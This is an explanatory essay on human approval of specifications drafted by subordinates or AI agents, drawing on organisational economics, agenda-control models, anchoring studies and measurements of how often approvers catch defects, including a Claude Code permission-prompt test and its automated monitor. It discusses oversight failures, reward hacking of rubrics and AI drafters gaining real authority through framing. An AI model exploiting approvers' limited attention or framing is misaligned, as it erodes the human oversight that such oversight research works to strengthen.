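# Human approval of specifications written by subordinates or by AI

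## Writing a specification and approving one

A specification is a text that sets out what a system, project or model should do and how people will judge its success. Software teams write one before they build a program, and scientists write one before they run a study on people. Often a subordinate or contractor writes the draft, and the person in charge reads and approves it. AI systems now do much of this drafting in software. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, counted 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public code repositories (one automatic app generator accounts for 13,749 of the repositories). Developers added 99.7% of the files in 2025 or later. The practitioners interviewed for the study mostly had an AI agent write the draft and then reviewed it themselves.

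Suppose a manager at an online shop asks an AI agent to build a tool that pays refunds. The agent writes twelve requirements, including that the tool must find the order, confirm that the customer bought the item within the last thirty days, return the money to the card used for the purchase, and record the refund in the accounts. The manager reads all twelve, agrees with each of them and approves the list. None of them limits the size of a refund. Staff have always asked a supervisor before paying back a large sum, but nobody wrote that custom down, the agent did not ask about it, and the manager did not think of it while she was reading. Some weeks later the tool pays several thousand dollars on one false claim while meeting all twelve requirements.

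The list is the specification and the agent is its drafter. The manager is the approver, the person or body that must consent before a specification takes effect. The shop is the nominal principal, the party for whom the work is officially done, whether or not it helped shape the goals. The approver and the nominal principal are often different, and here the manager approves the list but the shop loses the money. Ratification is the approval of a specification that the approver did not write. The missing limit is an omission, something the specification should contain but does not. Omissions are hard to catch during ratification because an approver can check every line against what she knows and find nothing wrong.

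### The four steps of a decision

"Ratification" has a settled use in the economics of organisations. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why so many organisations survive whose decision-makers do not own the results. They divided a decision into four steps, which the refund tool also went through.

| Step | What it consists of | Who did it for the refund tool |
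|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating proposals | The agent, after a one-line request |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals to carry out | The manager |
| Implementation | Carrying out the ratified proposals | The agent |
| Monitoring | Measuring performance and giving rewards | The agent, with tests that it wrote |

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management" because the same people usually do both. They group ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They separate management from control to protect the firm's owners, its residual claimants, who keep whatever remains after the firm has paid everyone else and absorb any shortfall. A manager who proposes and runs a project but owns little of the firm can choose projects that serve the manager at the owners' expense. Their remedy is to give no one person exclusive rights to both manage and control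 the same decision. Auditors apply the idea on a small scale when they recommend that the clerk who sends out the bills have no role in receiving or recording the payments.

The argument also depends on who holds the relevant knowledge. Much of what a good decision requires is detailed, local and hard to pass on, and in a large organisation it is spread among many people. Letting those people make the proposals uses their knowledge, and having someone else ratify the proposals limits the damage they can do with it. Where one or two people hold nearly all the relevant knowledge, as in a small family business, Fama and Jensen consider it efficient to let them both manage and control. Such a firm protects itself instead by restricting ownership largely to the people who make the decisions, so that they bear the losses from their own mistakes.

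An AI agent that drafts a specification and then builds the product fits this scheme quite well, since initiation and implementation normally go together. It departs from the scheme when it also takes over monitoring. The agent in the refund case derives its tests from its own twelve requirements. No test checks that a $5,000 refund is refused, so every test passes. Relying on tests written by agents is common. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, and nearly all of them verified code mainly this way. The researchers warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can spread to all three. For that reason, some interviewees insisted that an agent must not review its own work.

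The approver is then left with only one of the four steps, and when she takes it she has little information except the drafter's text. Two safeguards that Fama and Jensen rely on are also missing. An AI agent owns no share of the result, so it lacks the incentive that protects a family firm. Superiors in a large organisation also learn a good deal from what colleagues notice about one another's work, but an agent that does the whole job alone has no colleagues.

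The theory fits the refund case imperfectly, though. Fama and Jensen worried about decision-makers who enrich themselves, but the agent left out the limit because it lacked a piece of local knowledge, and it gained nothing from the omission. Giving the decision to someone with different interests helps when the drafter is self-serving, but when the drafter is ignorant, a separate approver helps only if she has the missing knowledge and thinks of it while she reads.

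### Sign-off, ethics review and rubrics

In commercial software, ratification is called sign-off. In Wiegers's 1999 article *Customer Rights and Responsibilities*, an analyst interviews the customer's people, separates their actual needs from business rules and ideas for solutions, and writes a structured document, which the customer reviews and signs. The signed text becomes a baseline, which a standard engineering glossary, quoted in Modern Analyst's *The Line in the Sand*, defines as an agreed specification that "can be changed only through formal change control procedures". Developers build from the baseline, and a customer who later wants something else may have to renegotiate the price and the schedule. Writers disagree about what the signature means. O'Reilly's *Customer Sign-Off on Requirements* treats it as the customer's statement that the document contains every requirement. Wiegers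 thinks nobody can know all the requirements that early, and he would have the customer agree only that the document is "our best understanding" of them at the time. The refund manager has therefore vouched that no limit was needed if O'Reilly's reading is right, but has only accepted that adding one later will go through a change process if Wiegers's is.

When an AI agent replaces the analyst, the procedure stays much the same. In spec-driven development, the coding agent follows a specification that is usually also written by an AI agent. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes a four-phase workflow in which each phase produces a document that constrains the next. The workflow relies on human review at each checkpoint to keep the work in line with what people intended. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) likewise advises teams to treat AI-generated requirements as drafts until someone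 who knows the field has reviewed and approved them. Both works assume that the reviewer can tell whether a draft is faithful.

Medical and social research has a more elaborate procedure. Researchers write a protocol, their plan for a study on people, and in the United States an institutional review board (IRB) must approve it before the study starts, if the federal rules cover it. The US health department's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires the board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse, and officials of the institution cannot overrule a refusal. Before approving a study, the board must determine, among other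 things, that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits, and that each participant will give informed consent. These criteria come from the regulation rather than from the protocol's drafter, so a protocol with no plan for obtaining consent fails. The refund manager had no such list of criteria. The board also does some of the monitoring. It reviews many of the riskier studies again at least once a year, may send someone to observe, and can suspend a study that departs from its requirements. A single reviewer may approve some low-risk studies, but a refusal requires the full procedure.

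AI developers use another kind of specification to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check advice about chest pain in the same way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that developers grade answers to such open-ended questions with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. One criterion might be that the answer tells the patient when to call an ambulance. A second model, the judge, compares each answer with the rubric. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets, so an answer gets no credit for mentioning the ambulance if the rubric omits it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement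 Learning* (2026) describes this reward as a "proxy objective", a stand-in for the quality that the developers want.

Models usually write these rubrics as well, because there are too many for people to write. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o reference answers to about 20,000 medical questions and had it write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. GPT-4o labelled each criterion on a scale from "Essential" to "Optional", or as a pitfall. The researchers used the resulting criteria, roughly 140,000 to 400,000 in total, directly as rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models propose criteria independently and an automatic step merges them into one checklist.

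Unlike rubrics, the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has no written criteria. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of short clips of behaviour in Atari games and simulated robots. A reward model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The standard lies in many separate choices and in the numbers inside the reward model, so nobody can read it through before training begins. Gunjal and colleagues add that these reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as answer length. By contrast, the approver of a rubric can add or strike out lines before training starts, much as a customer can with a list of requirements. The disadvantage is that she has to judge a rule and imagine what a model will do to satisfy it,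 whereas people who compare two behaviours judge what they have just seen.

### What to compare approval with

Judging the value of an approval requires comparing it both with using the same draft unapproved and with having the approver write the specification herself.

The manager's half hour of reading made no difference to this defect in the refund tool, because without her approval the shop would have had the same tool with the same gap. Her approval may even have done harm, if the finance department skipped a check of its own because a manager had already signed. It is less clear whether the result would have been better if she had written the requirements herself. She would have had to think a payment through from beginning to end, and the custom of asking a supervisor might have occurred to her. She might also have forgotten it, along with two or three of the items that the agent got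 right. Specifications written by people have faults too, so the faults of an AI draft count against ratification only if the approver would have avoided them by writing the specification herself in the time she could spare.

A single story cannot settle either comparison. That would take many drafts, with a count of how many seriously defective ones the approver stops (her catch rate) and how many sound ones she delays. Agarwal and colleagues propose, as future work, a study that would cover both comparisons. Researchers would collect acceptance criteria, the conditions under which finished work counts as correct. Some would be written by people, some written by an agent and reviewed by people, and some not reviewed by anyone. The researchers would then count the defects that the tests for each group miss.

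The best argument for ratification is that people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. The preference experiments support this, since Christiano and colleagues trained complex new behaviours with about an hour of feedback from non-experts. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that a person can hardly control a simulated body with many joints and an inhuman shape, but finds it more natural to rank a machine's attempts. This applies only in part to specifications. The people in the experiments chose the better of two behaviours they could see, while the refund manager had a single text and nothing to compare it with. Wiegers observes that it is difficult to envision working software from a written specification, and he recommends prototypes for that reason.

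A draft can also help people work out what they want. Some of the practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues found that working on a specification with an agent made their own aims clearer, and that the draft exposed points they had not yet decided. One of them reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?" These practitioners were volunteers with an interest in the method, and they were describing several rounds of exchange in which the agent asked questions, rather than a single reading followed by approval. AI drafting also saves labour. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites an experiment by Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot in which 91.7% of the ratings for time saved by AI-written test scenarios fell in the top two categories. Those ratings do not measure whether the scenarios were right. The same paper leaves that judgment to people, whose effort moves from expressing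 what they intend to checking whether a draft expresses it accurately.

Approvers may consent to things they have not understood, in the simplest case because they have not read them. Wiegers imagines a customer who signed because the developers would not start otherwise, and who complains on delivery: "I didn't have time to read them all. I trusted you guys". In course notes from five years later, *In Search of Excellent Requirements* (2004), Wiegers answers the question of what a sign-off means with "Sometimes nothing!" More time and a stricter procedure might help that customer. They would have helped the refund manager less. She read and understood every line, but did not realize that she was agreeing to refunds of any size, because the agent had chosen the twelve subjects she would think about. Political scientists call this kind of power agenda control.

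## How the drafter shapes what the approver can choose

### Take it or leave it

The standard model of agenda control comes from local politics. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies referendums in which a school board or public agency proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the law sets a fallback, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The agency wants to spend as much as it can, while each voter likes a budget less the further it is from their ideal level of spending. The agency knows what the voters want, and the voters know what they are voting on, so the agency's power comes only from choosing the one alternative that voters will compare with the fallback.

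The same logic works with a single approver. Suppose a manager wants a reporting system with 50 features and minds a surplus feature as much as a missing one. The existing system has 20, and she keeps it if she rejects a contractor's draft specification. The contractor earns a fee for each feature and would like to build 90. The existing system is 30 features short of her ideal, so she prefers any system with 21 to 79 features to keeping it. The contractor proposes 79 and she approves, although she is hardly better off than before. If the existing system had 45 features, she would reject a proposal for 55 or more. If she could amend the draft, she would cut it to 50 features.

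| Arrangement | Features built | Distance from the 50 she wants |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor decides alone | 90 | 40 |
| She can only approve or reject, and the existing system has 20 | 79 | 29 |
| She can only approve or reject, and the existing system has 45 | 54 | 4 |
| She can amend the draft | 50 | 0 |

With the poor existing system, the approver's approval brings the result 11 features closer to what she wants than no approval would. Writing the specification herself would bring it 40 features closer, if she could do it.

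A bad fallback therefore strengthens the drafter. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that asks voters to pay for a new bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though the old bridge's condition doesn't affect how big a new one is worth building. A budget reform then before Congress was meant to cut waste by making federal programmes justify their spending from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that it could instead lead to larger budgets, because an agency could threaten voters or legislators with no programme at all. A company that stops all work on a project until someone approves a specification gives its drafters a similar advantage.

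Romer and Rosenthal also saw a way to test the model in Oregon, where school districts could spend a base amount set in 1916, plus 6% a year, without a vote, but needed voters' consent for anything more. If agenda control matters, districts with a low base should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high one, whereas the base should make no difference if proposals compete freely. They were still developing the test when they published the paper.

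In most organisations, rejecting a draft means waiting for a new one. Suppose that rejecting the contractor's draft would get the manager the 50 features she wants, but four weeks later, and that she minds each week of delay as much as being five features off. Rejection is then as bad for her as being 20 features off, so she will accept extra features as long as the total is under 70. If a new draft took only two weeks, the limit would be 60. The number of features in the existing system no longer matters, because her alternative to accepting the draft is now a delay. A drafter can gain the same advantage by submitting shortly before a deadline, without changing the text.

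### Knowing more than the approver

The manager in this example knows exactly what the contractor is offering, but approvers often don't. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models what happens when they don't. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In the model, a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at first. Each investigates and learns either everything about the projects' value or nothing. An informed boss picks her own favourite, while an uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends. If neither is informed, they do nothing, because at least one of the projects would be a disaster.

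Suppose the boss holds all the formal authority and becomes informed with probability 0.2, while the subordinate becomes informed with probability 0.9. The boss makes a real choice in 20% of cases. She signs the subordinate's choice in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, and in the remaining 8% there is no project.

Signing without knowing can still be sensible. Refusing the proposal would leave her with nothing, choosing a project herself would be a gamble, and investigating takes time she could spend on something else. Her loss depends on congruence, Aghion and Tirole's term for the share of her best possible profit that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. Suppose her own favourite is worth $100,000. She can then expect $88,400 overall if congruence is 0.95, and $41,600 if it is 0.3. If their interests are perfectly aligned, she can expect $92,000 whichever of them decides. Raising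 her chance of being informed from 0.2 to 0.3 would gain her $1,450 in the 0.95 case and $7,300 in the 0.3 case, not counting the time she spends. An approver who has good reason to trust the drafter is therefore right to check lightly.

Aghion and Tirole add that checking can backfire, because a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. They conclude that a well-run firm gives its managers more subordinates than they can supervise, which makes the managers' promise not to interfere believable. This argument is weaker for an AI drafter, whose effort does not obviously depend on how often a manager overrules it.

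The subordinate can also make the boss's own investigation easier by sharing information, but a better-informed boss will more often choose her favourite option over his. In the model, he gains from helping her only if he expects her favourite to give him a share of his maximum benefit that is greater than his own chance of being informed. With the figures above, that share must exceed 90%. Well-informed drafters could help an approver most, but they have the least reason to do so unless their interests nearly coincide with hers.

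Time pressure has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss investigates less when a project will soon lose its value, and doesn't investigate at all if her interests are aligned closely enough with the subordinate's. They give the examples of company directors and external thesis examiners, who usually have to approve a document if they get involved only after it arrives. A subordinate with a self-serving proposal may therefore have a reason to submit it late, although an alert boss can treat lateness as a warning.

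*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep the formal right to sign. The refund tool from the previous section fits this description, but it also shows a gap in Aghion and Tirole's theory, which assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing will admit it and recommend doing nothing. The refund agent drafted a full list without detecting that it was missing anything, so aligned interests gave no protection.

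Even an uninformed approver has some leverage. In a variant of the model, one project would harm the boss, and she can refuse to sign until the subordinate produces evidence that rules it out. The refund manager could have asked for proof of the largest sum the tool would ever pay, if she had thought about the size of refunds.

### Starting from someone else's draft

In both models, an approver who has the facts knows what she wants. But psychologists have found that a starting point can change people's judgments. Anchoring is the tendency for a person's answer to be drawn toward the first answer they see. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, from 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent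 among those who saw it stop at 65. The default effect is a related tendency to keep whatever option is already selected.

A draft is a much more plausible starting point than a wheel. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 people who labelled excerpts from community conversations, mostly about vaccination and local services in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the labels it had proposed for the same excerpts. When people saw the suggestions and could freely ignore them, majorities chose 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. In the version closest to a default, where the suggested labels were already highlighted on the form, all five people chose 38% of the suggestions, compared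 with 8% when people didn't see them.

The people who saw suggestions worked no faster than the others and failed no more comprehension checks, so laziness is a poor explanation. In most versions of the experiment they also felt more confident. The effect was large enough to change the conclusions a health department might draw. Majorities of unaided participants found "basing decisions on data" as a motive in 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, compared with 19 for majorities of those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. Many of these labels have no single right answer, so the experiment can't show that the added labels were mistakes. The participants were also crowd workers, and experts might resist more.

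*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which six cancer specialists in Boston first answered simulated patient messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until the replies were fit to send. The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies resembled the drafts in content and differed clearly from the physicians' own replies. The drafts contained more general education and self-care advice than the physicians' own replies, and less often told the patient to come in. When the physicians worked from drafts, agreement between them rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues suspect that the physicians had adopted the model's assessment of the case as well as its wording. That could matter because in 11 of their 156 assessments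 the physicians judged that the draft risked severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it risked death, mostly because the draft misjudged how urgent the problem was. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but approvers would have no more reason to depart from better drafts.

Editing can also look more thorough than it is. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians changed 31.5% of the text of AI-written summaries of hospital stays, but the meaning, by one measure, changed by only 2.4%. For summaries drafted by other physicians, the figures were 44.8% and 4.9%. The editors left the substance mostly alone in both cases, and they may have changed the AI drafts less because those drafts needed less work.

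People depart from drafts more readily when starting afresh takes little effort or when they have a reason to differ. A clinician can answer most patient messages from scratch in a few minutes. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians in one hospital started from the AI draft in 58% of cases, and that those who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found lower use in other live pilots, where clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches, half of them with a chatbot. Most of the chatbot users asked it for a complete draft. Their finished texts varied far more than those drafts did,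 though by most measures still less than texts that people wrote alone. In the larger trial, users whose bonus depended on originality moved clearly further from the AI's text than users whose bonus depended on technical quality. A manager who mainly wants the project to start has little such incentive to depart from a draft.

Having the AI supply less than a full draft may also help. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people wrote about a short story with and without AI suggestions. When the AI gave a complete answer, people's wording and sentence structure became more like the AI's, while bullet points had no clear effect on either. However, the full answers and the bullet points were used in different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

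### Approval as evidence of what the approver wants

Whoever carries out an approved specification has to fill its gaps, and how well they can do this depends partly on how much the text reveals about the approver's wishes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem for goals that people write themselves. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward function, the formula that scores the robot's behaviour, does not mention lava. A robot that takes the formula literally will drive through any lava it meets.

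Inverse Reward Design treats the written reward as evidence about the true goal. It assumes that the probability of Alice writing a particular reward is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is how well the resulting behaviour would serve her true goal in the surroundings she had in mind, and β is how good a designer she is. The robot then infers which goals could have led her to write that reward. A goal that includes avoiding lava and a goal that ignores lava would produce the same behaviour on dirt and grass, so her not mentioning lava does not favour either one. The robot remains uncertain about lava and, if it plans cautiously, goes around it. The higher β is, the more the robot trusts what she wrote.

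An approver's choice reveals less than Alice's did, because Alice chose her reward from everything she could have written, while an approver chooses only between the draft and the fallback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) provides a general way to see this by interpreting each piece of human feedback as a choice from a particular set of options. If the manager had written a specification with 79 features herself, the natural guess would be that she wants about 79. Her approval of the contractor's 79, when the alternative was 20, shows only that she wants at least 50, since a manager who wanted 50, 79 or 95 would have signed.

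Approval is even weaker evidence of what the approver wants when she rarely refuses. Suppose a draft has an even chance of matching what she wants. If she approves 95% of the drafts that match and 10% of those that don't, her approval raises the chance to 90%. If she instead approves 80% of those that don't match, it raises the chance only to 54%. A line she has rewritten is better evidence than the lines around it, because she supplied the content herself.

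Omissions are the hardest part to interpret. Alice's failure to mention lava at least reflected what she was thinking about, but the omission of large refunds reflected what the agent was thinking about when it drafted the list. An agent that treated the manager's approval as weak evidence would have noticed that the list didn't cover unusually large sums and asked her before paying out several thousand dollars. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise suggest that a robot unsure of its goal could ask for help.

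Asking the approver afterwards does not always reveal what she originally wanted, because the draft may have changed her mind. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions while a biased AI offered to complete their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their stated attitudes moved towards the AI's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Views on how a refund tool should work are probably less settled than views on the death penalty, and so easier to shift.

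### What limits the drafter

In the feature example, the right to amend removes the contractor's whole advantage because the manager knows she wants 50. It helps less when the approver lacks information or has absorbed the draft's assumptions. The Boston physicians could change anything in the drafts, but their replies still followed them.

Rival drafters can help even an approver who is not allowed to amend drafts. Suppose a second contractor wants only 10 features and the manager will pick whichever draft is closer to 50. Each contractor has a reason to move towards 50 to keep the other from winning. Romer and Rosenthal find that open competition between proposals can produce the outcome the median voter wants, but they leave open how much power a setter keeps when it is hard for rivals to compete for the role. *Behavioural feasible set* cites work by Dewatripont and Tirole in which opposing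 advocates expose each other's selective use of information. These benefits depend on the rivals wanting or knowing different things. Two contractors who both want 90 features, and who care only about how many get built, can both propose 79. Different AI models may also share blind spots. In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the labels from GPT-4 and from Meta's Llama matched each other better than either matched those of unaided people.

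Repeated dealings might also weaken the drafter. An approver who expects another proposal can reject the first one, and a drafter who is unsure what she will accept may have to offer more each time. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) sets out this reasoning, but it also constructs an equilibrium in which the proposer does as well as if it could commit in advance to a fixed series of offers. Willingness to wait therefore does not guarantee the approver a better deal. The approver also can't build a reputation for refusing bad drafts unless the drafter remembers the refusals. A contractor will remember them, but an AI agent that starts each project afresh will know about them only if someone includes them in its instructions.

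The most important limit may leave no trace in the records. The contractor wanted 90 features but proposed 79 because he knew that the manager would reject 90. Her power to refuse removed 11 features, even though she never used it. Aghion and Tirole likewise point out that anyone who measures authority by how often bosses overrule their subordinates has to allow for the proposals that subordinates never made. Scientists who rewrite a study plan before an ethics board sees it may be responding to the same pressure. An approver who signs every draft may therefore have a strong influence or none, and nobody can tell which from her signing record.

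A drafter who anticipates the approver's objections may still not write what she wants. If his preferences differ from hers, he has a reason to find out which drafts she will accept and offer the one he likes best. In the feature example, he would offer 79, which is almost the worst specification she would sign. He also has to know what she would object to in order to anticipate it, and the refund agent did not know this.

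## Measuring what an approval catches

Measuring an approver's judgement requires giving her drafts of known quality and calculating two rates. The catch rate is the share of seriously defective drafts that she rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of sound drafts that she rejects.

### From two rates to one result

The organisation that uses the approved drafts wants to know what share of them are defective. Suppose that 1,000 drafts reach an approver, that 100 are seriously defective, and that she refuses 3% of the 900 sound ones, approving 873. If she catches 13.6% of the defective drafts, she also approves about 86 of them, so 9.0% of the approved drafts are defective, compared with 10% without review. If she catches 60%, she approves only 40 defective drafts, and the share falls to 4.4%.

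In general, if p is the share of defective drafts before approval, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, the share of defective drafts among those approved is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When c equals f, this fraction equals p, so approval has not changed the share of drafts that are defective. If an approver refuses 39% of defective drafts and 39% of sound ones, she approves 61 defective drafts and 549 sound ones. The defective share is still 10%, even though her refusal rate makes her look strict.

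| Approver | Defective drafts approved | Sound drafts approved | Defective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Catches 13.6%, refuses 3% of sound drafts | 86 | 873 | 9.0% |
| Catches 60%, refuses 3% of sound drafts | 40 | 873 | 4.4% |
| Refuses 39% of all drafts | 61 | 549 | 10% |

The approver who refuses 39% of drafts lets through fewer defective ones than an approver who signs everything, but only because less work goes ahead. If the drafters replace each refused draft with another of the same average quality, about as many defective drafts will get through as if the approver had signed everything.

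Review can be worth its cost even when the catch rate is low. The approver who catches 13.6% reads about 74 drafts for each defective one she stops. Ignoring the delay to sound drafts, her reviews are worthwhile if an average defect costs more than 74 times as much as a review.

### One dangerous command per tester

The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, used to ask for the user's permission before most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check by a second model the default for most subscribers, and published its evidence for the change. Users had approved 97% of the permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Neither number measures the share of bad commands or plans that users caught. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect approver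 might also approve 97% of them.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without running anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way) blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

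The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did as well late in a session as early. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped 6 that it allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, so human approval would have added about half a percentage point to the check's catch rate.

The company gives no false rejection rate for the testers. The 3% in the table is inferred from ordinary use, on the assumption that dangerous commands are rare and so nearly all the prompts users refuse are for harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company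 examined, the check had flagged the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. That weakness would matter more for a specification, where the main question is what somebody wanted.

The test supports Anthropic's own product decision, but Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. He also points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic had earlier written that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression".

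A developer may see hundreds of commands in a day but only a few specifications, so habit should do less harm to specification review. But a specification is longer, and its defects are harder to notice than the danger in a command that deletes a database. The plans that users rejected 39% of the time are closer to specifications, so people do seem to engage with them. That doesn't show that they caught errors, because a user may reject a plan after changing her mind or because she prefers another approach. Nobody has counted how many of the rejected or the approved plans were bad.

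Two other experiments measured both rates and found higher catch rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. Yan (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which nobody had requested.

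| Approvers | How common bad actions were | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, people who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Half | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best prompt | Half | 75.8% | 14.2% |

The best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. If 10% of actions were defective, the study's rates imply that 3.0% of those approved with this prompt would be defective, compared with 6.3% with the ordinary prompt. However, people would also hold up 128 of every 900 sound actions instead of 75. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. A plain log with the same facts reached a catch rate of 67.5%, and the sample was too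 small to show that arranging them better helped further.

A catch rate also depends on what counts as a defect. Of the people in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip. Some of the approvals counted as misses were probably for actions that the person welcomed.

Another group in that study wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which resembles an approver writing the specification herself. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the people who were asked to approve each action. Most of its rules (114 of 140) were "ask", which postponed the decision, and its members then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People in all the groups reported a high degree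 of control, so an approver's sense of control is not a reliable measure of how much the approver catches.

### Why approvers stop noticing

Several things could explain why the testers did so much worse than the people in the other two experiments. They were busy with another task, they saw many more prompts, and the dangerous prompt was rare.

Repetition alone reduces detection. Norman Mackworth found in 1948 that people watching for occasional signals missed more of them after the first half hour, an effect psychologists now call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the effect, but urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. One explanation is that people expect too many signals at first, then respond less often as they see how few there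 are. A tester who has just seen 50 harmless prompts has good evidence that the next will be harmless too. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation covers all the findings.

Rare defects are also harder to catch than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when half did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to report one, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless item did not reliably change. For an approver, this would mean that the catch rate and the false rejection rate both fall when defects are rare. Small studies found the largest shifts, so the average shift is probably overestimated.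 Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses to lapses of attention instead. The cause matters for the remedy, because a rest may help an approver whose mind wanders but won't change how often she expects to find a defect.

Approvers also get little useful feedback. A missed defect may never surface, or may surface months later, when someone else may be dealing with it. But more feedback is not always better. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward answering that nothing was there when people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because nearly all those messages confirmed that nothing had been there. An approver whose projects mostly turn out well gets similarly reassuring feedback. Caruso and colleagues also cite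 a mammography experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report a cancer.

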